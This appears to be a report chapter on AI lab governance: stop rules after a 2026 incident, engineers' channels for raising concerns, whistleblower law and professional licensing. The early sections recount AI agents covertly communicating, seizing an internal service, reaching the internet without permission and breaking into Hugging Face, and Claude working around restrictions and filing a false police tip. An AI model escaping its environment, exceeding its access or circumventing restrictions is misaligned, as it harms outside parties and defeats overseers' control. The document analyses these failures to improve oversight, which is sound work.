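Unlike scheduled code reviews, sign-offs and audits, a warning can come at any time, and whoever is on call may have to decide quickly whether to halt work that colleagues want to finish. A team can make much of this decision in advance with a stop rule that specifies which warnings require a halt, who must stop the work and how quickly.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed the first signs of trouble about six weeks earlier.

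### What staff knew and when

The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What staff knew | Who could stop the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent exchanging messages with others through an internal service, and cases of forbidden internet access | Unclear | Training continued |
| 27 June | On-call staff had traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, which were misusing the same service | On-call staff could advise a stop; it is unclear who had the final say | The test continued |
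| 4–5 July | The service had failed, and responders found that someone or something had taken control of it | Incident responders | They took the service offline |
| 7 July | Responders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about | Unclear who approved the restart | Hacking tests resumed |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual use of internal accounts | Incident responders | Tests ran for five and a half more hours before responders began to stop them |

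Staff investigated the security alert on 27 June and correctly identified the test responsible, but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's account of that day doesn't include a reason. One possibility is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so behaviour that would have alarmed staff elsewhere looked like part of the exercise. Agents had already taken control of the internal service on 26 June, but responders discovered this only after the service failed on 4 July.

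The response on 5 July was much stronger. Responders revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw in it to its maker. But the leaders in charge didn't know that agents had been using the service to communicate, or why that mattered. One team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier. The leaders handled the takeover as a security breach of that one service, and the tests resumed once responders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

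Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that their own agents were responsible until 20 July, after the second alert. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

Delay also made the 19 July incident worse. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. The decision to stop did not take effect everywhere at once. By 23 July, staff believed they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

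OpenAI did pause internal access to a different model that summer, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Staff restored limited access only after building new tests and adding monitoring. OpenAI was therefore able to halt a model when the people in charge recognised a problem, so a general unwillingness to stop is a less likely explanation for its inaction in May and June.

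### Why nobody stopped the tests sooner

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". It blames weak escalation, safeguards that didn't cover the tests involved, and models that had learned to cheat on hard tasks.

Part of the problem was that staff, by OpenAI's account, did not yet understand the wider implications of agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Training might have helped. OpenAI could have shown on-call staff examples of agents stepping outside a task and had them practise deciding whether to intervene. The 27 June alert would now be an obvious basis for such an exercise. But a course in June could have covered only the dangers its teachers had thought of, and OpenAI says agents' behaviour can take new forms that don't fit its usual categories of safety or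 security incident.

Training would have helped less with the information that never reached the leaders. A course can tell engineers to report odd behaviour, but the team that saw it in May might have had no reason to think that a separate group of responders would need to know in July. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate and which teams must take part in the response. This change to supervision would work even if an engineer didn't see why an observation was important, as long as they recognised it as one of the defined behaviours.

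A third cause was missing monitoring, which no training course could have fixed. OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, but hadn't run it on these tests. The company had also left out protections that its customers get. In later experiments, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test when run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI had omitted some safeguards on purpose to measure the models' full capabilities, so it depended more on its staff to step in.

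OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the incident is a favourable test because the company used what it learned from it to improve the monitors. They might do worse on a new kind of misbehaviour. More importantly, an alert doesn't stop anything by itself. Staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue.

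Pressure to release a model is harder to assess. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch deadline. But the tests inform the safeguards for models that OpenAI does plan to launch, and stopping research is expensive. The company later described the "great cost and delays" of securing its research environment. OpenAI doesn't list commercial pressure among the causes, but few companies would disclose it voluntarily.

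The lack of a clear stop rule best explains why the test on 27 June continued until someone was persuaded that it had to stop. Better judgement might have led the on-call staff to a different decision, but if the rule had been that unauthorised communication or internet access halts a test, they would not have had to judge how serious it was.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, handled a similar decision better a few weeks later. OpenAI reports that on 28 July the institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers by an OpenAI model during a hacking test. The institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, even though the model's scheme hadn't worked. It regarded the model's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and weren't required for the task.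 Its staff had the advantage of working a week after the Hugging Face incident became public, when any tester would have been on guard.

### The August rule and the burden of proof

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new procedure:

1. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
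2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under the new rule, the last step is to stop work unless someone shows that it is safe to ignore the alarm, so uncertainty is a reason to pause. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test continued unless someone showed that it had to stop.

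An invented example shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a pause costs one unit of lost work, and letting a real violation continue costs 20. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, carrying on has an expected cost of 20*p*, so pausing is cheaper whenever

20*p* > 1, or *p* > 5%.

Staff who think an alarm is 40% likely to be real should therefore pause, since carrying on has an expected loss of eight units. If they had to be fairly sure of a violation before stopping, they would carry on. The August rule leads to the right decision in this example as long as "conclusively" means at least 95% sure that the alarm is false. A less serious violation must be more likely to justify a pause, which is a good reason to reserve the rule for critical boundaries. If every minor alert could halt a training run, staff would soon get used to dismissing alerts.

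The rule would have made the decision on 27 June easy. Staff couldn't have called the alarm false, because they had confirmed that the activity was real, and any disagreement was only about whether it mattered. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before agents read the stored secrets. Both conclusions assume that the system would have graded the alerts as likely critical violations. Otherwise, the rule wouldn't have applied and staff would have had to use their own judgement.

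The rule has other gaps. OpenAI "expects" teams to pause, which is weaker than requiring it, and three teams share the decision with no named person making the final call. The research team helps decide whether the alarm is false, even though it may want its own experiment to continue. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, which would at least stop them from continuing by default.

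The 30-minute rule also doesn't cover restarts. The restart on 7 July was arguably the worst decision, because by then OpenAI knew that something had taken over one of its systems. After the incident, the company reviewed each type of research work separately before letting it resume, and promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart. Those reviews are useful only if the person approving the restart knows what earlier teams saw.

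OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. In August, the monitoring covered training by trial and error and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, could use tools. For Astra, a more powerful model then in development, it covered all use with tools.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold, after finding early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that policy had committed the company to pausing development at this level while it worked out further protections. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The case favours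 writing down stop rules early, although on-call staff responding to an alert at night have minutes to decide, rather than the weeks managers have when considering a pause over a model's abilities.

### A test in September and the changes in November

A real incident tested the August procedure on 20 September, when an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop until about two and a half hours after that. The times come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article summarising OpenAI's account.

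Detection had clearly improved. In May, agents had found ways onto the internet and the information never reached the people who needed it, whereas in September a person was looking at the problem within 20 minutes. Staff also stopped the work faster than in July, when it took five and a half hours. But if unauthorised internet access counted as a likely critical violation, as it surely should, they missed the 30-minute target by about two hours. They may have spent that time debating whether to stop or trying to shut the work down, and the remedy depends on which. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

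Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, cites an alert that did not lead to the expected stop as one reason for OpenAI to revise its procedures. The November changes address both possible causes of delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks models running across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. Its central record of running models should also make staff less likely to overlook one, as they did until 29 July. If Control Room itself fails, it stops the models' output, so a fault interrupts research rather than leaving staff unable to stop the models.

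Carrying out a decision to stop takes 35 seconds, but in June the staff had decided not to stop. Another change matters more for such cases. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, OpenAI's system now stops the job automatically as well as paging security staff, so nobody has to judge whether that particular warning justifies a stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes these measures as part of a wider scheme that requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

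In September, OpenAI also proposed requiring safety documentation as a condition for continuing training runs. Developers would have to justify continuing throughout the run, even before anything goes wrong, rather than only in the half hour after an alarm. However, a team could still write a convincing document that overlooks the most important danger.

There is little evidence yet on whether the November changes work. The September incident shows that OpenAI's monitoring can catch a real breach quickly, but it happened before Control Room existed. Outside evaluators may soon provide more evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. They would learn most about the stop rule by timing staff responses to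 real alerts and unannounced drills, and by checking who dismissed alarms as false and whether those people were right.

### Anthropic's two-month delay

In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a similar pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

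In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

This failure differs from OpenAI's in June, when staff had a warning and chose to continue. If most of the two months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, a 30-minute stop rule would have made no difference, because there was no alarm to trigger it. If staff knew about it and were slow to tell the police, a reporting deadline would have helped. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so a rule like OpenAI's in August, which covered only highly capable models, might not have applied to it, even though a model can fill in a form without being good at hacking.

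Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Staff running a test no longer have to notice a false tip in time, because the model can't send one. This is more dependable than asking people to react faster, but it makes tests less realistic for models that will use the web once released. The suspension also doesn't cover Claude's everyday use inside the company, where some of the unintended actions took place. Because access is only suspended, Anthropic will eventually have to decide whether it is safe to restore it. OpenAI got the same kind of decision wrong on 7 July.

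## Enabling developers to raise concerns

A stop rule covers only the dangers that a company anticipated. Someone has to notice any other danger and report it to a person who can act on it. Several groups of researchers argue that developers already notice plenty of dangers but that companies give them too little power to act. If they are right, teaching developers more about ethics will achieve little.

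### Whether developers know the risks but can't act

Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) make this argument most forcefully in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*. They interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They used grounded theory, building an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. Every participant fitted a pattern the paper calls "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They saw the harm AI could do and often wanted to prevent it, but couldn't change what their organisation built.

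The paper gives five causes:

- Engineers who work on one layer of a system are far from its users, so responsibility for harm is fragmented.
- Companies leave ethics to tools and checklists.
- Leaders reward speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down engineers' motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements that they have no training to make.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that many participants described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. The researchers also describe "compliance theatre", in which an organisation signals its commitment to ethics without consistently practising it.

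The paper's conclusion that more ethics training "will not fix this" goes further than its evidence. A lack of training is the last of the five causes it lists. One participant also said of engineers' concerns that "none of them get raised", and if a concern isn't raised, nobody can tell whether managers would have acted on it.

*The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that developers have the will and considerable freedom to act ethically but lack the skill to handle the ethical problems of their field. In 2022, Griffin interviewed 40 developers around the world and asked 37 of them whether they had recently been unsure what the ethical thing to do was when working with data or a model, and 27 said yes. Only four developers described knowing what was right and being unable to do it. The question may have exaggerated this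 contrast, because asking about uncertainty was more likely to bring up dilemmas than cases where developers had tried to do the right thing and been blocked.

In one of the four blocked attempts, a developer noticed that a bank's model lent much less to women than to men, and their boss replied, "it is what it is". Another developer couldn't make a fix because the company had promised customers a release date. A third said that nobody listens to an ethical concern without proof, and that getting proof requires data the company restricts access to. Three of the four developers left their team or company. The other stayed, but believed that companies blacklist whistleblowers.

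Developers may also stay quiet for reasons of their own. In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Griffin and colleagues discuss the "problem of many hands", in which hundreds of people build a system and each can say that the harm was someone else's decision. They argue that companies have let developers be unthinking about their responsibilities, and that this is morally unjustifiable. They also find that developers feel responsible for more than their narrow role but lack a strong professional community to examine their choices. Even a good reporting channel won't help if an engineer keeps quiet because she thinks the lawyers will probably catch the problem.

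How much power a developer needs to get a concern resolved depends on what the concern is. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them. One had found an error that affected the safety of construction cranes, and the company investigated at once because recent accidents had made people nervous. Another suggested making a virtual-reality product more inclusive, for instance by letting people use it with one hand, and was told that nobody had asked for it. A third worked for a payday lender and objected to the business itself, which he felt was "not really a concern you can raise". Even relatively powerful engineers often failed to get their concerns resolved, and those who worried about money or their immigration status found it harder to object.

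A company's internal channel for raising concerns helps even less when another organisation causes the harm. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* argues that AI researchers often can't influence how their work is used, including by armed forces.

This evidence doesn't settle whether knowledge or power matters more. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, and they have a reason to describe themselves as thoughtful people whom their company held back. Widder and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The samples are also small, and the Manchester researchers plan a larger survey. To show that authority makes the difference, a study would have to compare similar teams whose engineers have different amounts of authority, and none of these studies does.

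Some evidence also suggests that not all developers know and care. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment, many professionals were willing to write software that cheats pollution tests. They imagined themselves as lead developers, so a lack of authority doesn't easily explain their answers.

Developers also need knowledge to recognize concerns worth raising. A better reporting channel wouldn't have changed the advice OpenAI's on-call staff gave in June, because they had seen the warning about the hacking test and misjudged it. Developers seem to want more teaching. All 38 whom Griffin asked thought they should have some education in ethics, though they generally preferred it as part of their daily work. Of the 40, 11 had received none.

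### From a manager to the press

A developer can take a concern to up to five places. The table shows the protection that applies when the concern is about a danger or violation covered by California's SB 53. The speeds for regulators and the public are informed guesses, as are most of the typical failures.

| Channel | Protection under California law | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
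| Manager | Yes | Possibly the same day, but with no deadline | The manager doesn't pass it on |
| Anonymous internal report | Yes | Monthly updates on the investigation | The details reveal who wrote it |
| Board | Probably, since directors have authority over staff | Quarterly, unless someone goes to directors directly | Directors see only a summary |
| Regulator | Yes | Probably weeks or months | Officials lack the evidence or expertise to act |
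| Public | SB 53 doesn't list the press or public | Attention within hours, change much later if at all | The employer enforces a confidentiality agreement |

Most developers start with people they know. When Griffin asked where they had gone or would go for help with an ethical question, 15 mentioned colleagues and 11 their manager or someone further up. Nine said there was nowhere to go, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics. A manager can often fix a problem faster than anyone else, but may also be the person with the most to lose from a delayed launch. Putting the concern in writing helps because the manager can't later claim not to have heard it.

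Anonymous reporting lets developers bypass an unhelpful manager. It works poorly when only three people ran the test in question, because the company can easily guess who wrote the report. Investigators also need a way to question the author without learning who it is. Otherwise, they may be unable to act on a vague report, even if everyone takes it seriously.

A board is most useful when the complaint is about a senior executive, since an investigator who works for that executive can hardly be impartial. But directors who hear about concerns every three months may learn of them too late. Major models come out almost as often, so a developer could report a fault in a new model and see that model released before the board next discusses concerns.

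Reporting a concern to a regulator takes the decision outside the company. SB 53 lists regulators and managers as alternatives, so an employee doesn't have to try the manager first. Going to the press is the riskiest choice. One developer in Griffin's interviews expected that speaking to a journalist would lead to a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and that going to senior managers would lead to ridicule or dismissal.

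These channels suit slow-moving problems, such as a company quietly dropping a safety test, but not emergencies like the Hugging Face break-in, where the first monthly update would have arrived after the damage was done.

### Who the law protects

SB 53 protects two groups of workers covered by California employment law. "Covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. An engineer who works on a product and notices something alarming by accident may not qualify.

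The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. Under the definition reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026), a model must risk materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose an engineer finds that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses in rare cases and is likely to hurt ten people. SB 53 doesn't protect a report about that danger alone, so the engineer would have to rely on other laws or show that the company had broken a law.

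According to Kodama and Chen's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a covered employee can make a protected report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe the information, so an honest mistake shouldn't cost them their job. Kodama and Chen suggest consulting a lawyer before reporting, even through an internal channel.

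The company can't use a contract to stop covered employees from making these reports, and it must tell them about their rights. It can do this, according to the text on FindLaw, by sending them a written notice every year and making sure that each of them acknowledges it. The large developers that face SB 53's strictest requirements must also let covered employees report anonymously, and must give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, an employee who successfully sues over a breach of these protections can recover legal fees.

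These rules make it safer to raise a concern but don't require the company to fix anything. A monthly update saying that managers considered the report and decided to go ahead would seem to satisfy the law. Any California employee can report a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, but employees have little to report when a promise is as vague as OpenAI's "regular training".

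Since August 2026, staff whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. This adds legal force to the non-retaliation promise in the Code of Practice's measure on risk culture. These staff can contact the European AI Office through an online tool.

The US has no comparable federal law for AI workers. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (January 2026) described federal AI proposals as stalled. Illinois's SB 315 has provisions similar to California's. Because these protections come from state law, two engineers doing the same job at the same company can have different rights if they work in different states.

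### How companies' policies compare

The best comparison of company policies is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June. The institute scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good whistleblowing policy. It drew most of these features from international standards and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and added some specific to AI. The table gives the average scores of the four highest-scoring companies.

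| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0 overall, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. The institute gave no points where it found no information, so a low score can mean either a bad policy or a secret one. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a dedicated policy. Google's and Meta's scores rely partly on their own answers to a survey.

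The leading companies' policies for raising concerns have different gaps. Anthropic scored full marks for letting anonymous reporters and investigators talk to each other securely, while OpenAI, Google and Meta scored zero. But Anthropic scored zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which OpenAI and Google both had. Only OpenAI scored full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Each company could improve its policy considerably by copying the others.

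No company scored any points for watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation, or for measuring whether its system works. The lack of measurement matters most for judging these channels, because without figures outsiders can't tell a working channel from one that exists only to appear compliant. A company could count how many reports it received, how many led to a change in a model or a release, and how many of the people who reported were still employed a year later.

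A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta scored well for its written protections, but it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars former director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting a critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind claims that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his claim. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, citing sexual discrimination. Outsiders and colleagues who are deciding whether to speak up can rarely establish the true motive in cases like these.

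### What public dissent achieved in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing as a group is safer than complaining alone, because a company can't easily punish hundreds of people whose skills it needs. Widder and colleagues recommend helping engineers build this kind of collective power.

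Company leaders then moved toward the letter's position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. It also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

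It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if their rivals did the same. The letter may have made it easier for leaders to go further, but so may the Hugging Face incident, which became public a week earlier. The proposals face political opposition. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

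Two resignations followed the letter. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk and reports a response from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate supports Coxon's warning about extinction, but leaves open whether Anthropic is acting responsibly.

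By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent in training reached the internet, is some evidence that it does slow down. But the pause doesn't refute the complaint about culture, because a company can pause after an incident and still discourage staff from raising concerns beforehand.

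OpenAI announced new safety reviews in November, after both Robinson's departure and the September incident. The incident is the likelier cause because the new controls directly address that kind of failure. There is no good evidence that either resignation changed a deployed model.

### Whether to stay or leave

On 8 October 2026, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Hubinger takes the danger seriously and has stayed at one.

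One argument for leaving is that respected safety staff make a company look more responsible than it is and help it recruit and win customers. They may also improve its models enough to speed up the race that worries them. People who leave can usually speak more freely, unless they have signed an agreement like the one Meta enforced.

However, someone who leaves loses access to the information that made their warnings valuable, and the company may replace them with someone less concerned. If many of the most worried staff leave, those who remain may be slower to notice a hazard and less willing to delay a release. Three of the four blocked developers in Griffin's interviews left their team or company, and nothing suggests that their leaving fixed the problems they had found.

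The better choice probably depends on the kind of concern. An engineer who objects to a bug or a missing safeguard has a fair chance of fixing it from inside, as with the crane error. One who thinks the company shouldn't be building such powerful models at all is much like the engineer at the payday lender, and no reporting channel is likely to help. Staff who are unsure could check whether any of the last few serious concerns they or their colleagues raised changed a model or delayed a release.

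## Licensing AI engineers

Laws that protect engineers who report dangers don't stop a company from releasing the model anyway. Professional licensing could give engineers more power. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve each release, and approving a dangerous one could end that engineer's career, the company would have to fix the danger or find another engineer willing to take the risk.

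### How a licence controls conduct

A professional licence is permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else, and a professional body can withdraw it. A certificate is weaker, because it vouches for someone's competence without stopping anyone else from doing the work. Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, written by Knight and Leveson in 2002, explains how US states license engineers. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, draws mainly on medicine. Licensed professions control their members in five ways:

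- Exams keep out people who lack basic competence. Under the model law for US engineers, candidates must pass two and also need an accredited degree, four years' experience and recommendations from licensed engineers.
- The law reserves certain tasks for licence holders. When a road design needs state approval, for example, the engineer who authorises it must have a licence, but the other people who worked on it need not.
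- Courts apply a standard of care. They compare a doctor's work with what competent doctors ordinarily do, and a patient harmed by worse treatment can sue for malpractice.
- Professional duties override an employer's orders. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean giving them substandard care.
- A board investigates complaints and can order extra training, impose a fine or take away the licence.

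Professional duties are largely voluntary unless someone has the power to bar people who breach them from working. The ACM can expel a programmer who breaks its code of ethics, but Mittelstadt points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that the programmer can carry on working.

### Sharma's proposal

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants the US to license the people who build commercial AI products. She opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic. Evaluators found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them, and one review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to.

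A federal board would run the scheme, and Sharma suggests that half its members be people who don't practise AI engineering. The board would decide which tasks need a licence. Training a model would need one, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling data or testing would. She would exempt engineers doing academic research or open-source work because they aren't building products for the public, just as a doctor doing laboratory research isn't practising medicine.

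This exemption could leave some dangerous work unlicensed. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so its builders might not have needed a licence. The board could prevent this by requiring a licence to build any model above a certain level of capability, whether or not it is for sale.

The board and professional associations would also write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma would model these on the DSM, the manual that psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, testing draft criteria in the field and inviting public comment. If a major AI model comes out every 110 days, as a source cited by Gomez and colleagues estimates, about 20 would appear in six years. Sharma may be right that a profession can update its rules faster than a government can, but the DSM is poor evidence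 for it.

Sharma would make the engineer who gives an AI product final approval answerable for all of it, from its training data to its safety tests. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee applied the same principle after a walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City killed 114 people in 1981. The main engineer argued that everyone involved was responsible only for their own part of the design, but the committee ruled that the engineer whose seal approves a design answers for all of it.

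Sharma expects these rules to shift power from companies to engineers. An engineer told to skip a safety test could refuse because it would be malpractice, and any licensed replacement would have the same reason to refuse. If the profession decided that publishing the most capable models was against the public interest, Meta couldn't make its engineers publish one. Companies would probably pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a financial reason not to ask for dangerous shortcuts. Engineers could also keep their licences if they moved to a rival or a start-up.

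Licensing depends on discipline, because if the board rarely punishes anyone, a company will usually find a licensed engineer willing to sign. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards are short of money and tolerate poor care. She proposes generous funding, open proceedings and possibly enforcement by a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

Sharma's university, Fordham, reports that the policy adviser David Evan Harris mentioned her paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. But the EU's AI Act and SB 53 put their main duties on companies rather than individual engineers, and Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals would do the same.

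### Whether AI engineering can work like medicine

Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine and finds that AI development lacks four things that help doctors follow ethical principles. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether a licensing law could provide them.

| What medicine has | What Mittelstadt finds in AI development | Could a licensing law provide it? |
|---|---|---|
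| A shared aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put patients first | Developers, users and the people affected may want different things | The duty, but not the shared aim |
| Centuries of norms about what makes a good doctor | Short, abstract codes and developers from many backgrounds | Only slowly |
| Tested ways to turn principles into practice | Methods that researchers have tried mostly in universities | Only once someone shows which methods work |
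| Malpractice law, medical boards and licences | Few penalties for breaking a code | Yes |

Mittelstadt suggests that licensing start with developers of riskier or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, build on his comparison and argue that without a regulated profession there is nobody to impose standards on.

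Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is a reason to license engineers, since the process would force them to agree on standards. Other professions also work with incomplete knowledge; doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. Sharma's earlier article, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), argued that standards can begin by forbidding the worst practices and become more sophisticated later.

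That is a good answer for technical errors. Most engineers would agree that developers shouldn't test a medical model on the data they used to train it. It is less convincing for political questions. Sharma wants engineers to be able to refuse to build facial recognition for the police even where the state allows it, but engineers disagree about this, and voters may not want a professional board to settle it.

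There is also a dispute about who would set the standard of care. Sharma expects the standard to protect careful engineers, because jurors in malpractice cases must defer to experts on what the profession considers acceptable. This protection works best where a profession has clear customs, so AI engineers would benefit little at first. Knight and Leveson fear that jurors and insurers, few of whom are engineers, would gradually decide what counts as good engineering. They also warn that insurance could be expensive, with premiums in some professions reaching $50,000 a year.

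Many people build an AI system, and Mittelstadt warns that investigators can rarely trace a problem to one of them. Sharma's signing engineer solves this in theory, but the signer may be unable to check the whole product, since nobody on a team like Claude Code's has a complete picture of the codebase. A signer would have to rely on other people's tests. That could work if the standards listed the evidence a signer must see, such as the results of an independent attack on the model's safeguards, but without such a list the company would be paying someone to take the blame.

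Companies might also respond by moving the work abroad. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring any company that sells an AI product in the US to have a licensed engineer sign for it. But it would be much harder to stop Americans from downloading a model that a foreign company had published for free.

Even conscientious engineers need employers who let them act on their judgement, as Brian Boyd argues in *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* (The New Atlantis, 2026). He says that OpenAI pushed out many programmers who believed in its founding ideals. Mittelstadt adds that focusing on individual ethics diverts attention from harmful business models. Sharma answers that a licence gives engineers the backing of an institution their employer doesn't control. With a licence, a developer Griffin interviewed could have cited a professional rule when their boss shrugged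 off a bank model's bias against women. But a licence wouldn't make a company hire enough safety staff or stop rewarding speed, so governments would also need to keep regulating companies.

### Licensing software engineers in the United States

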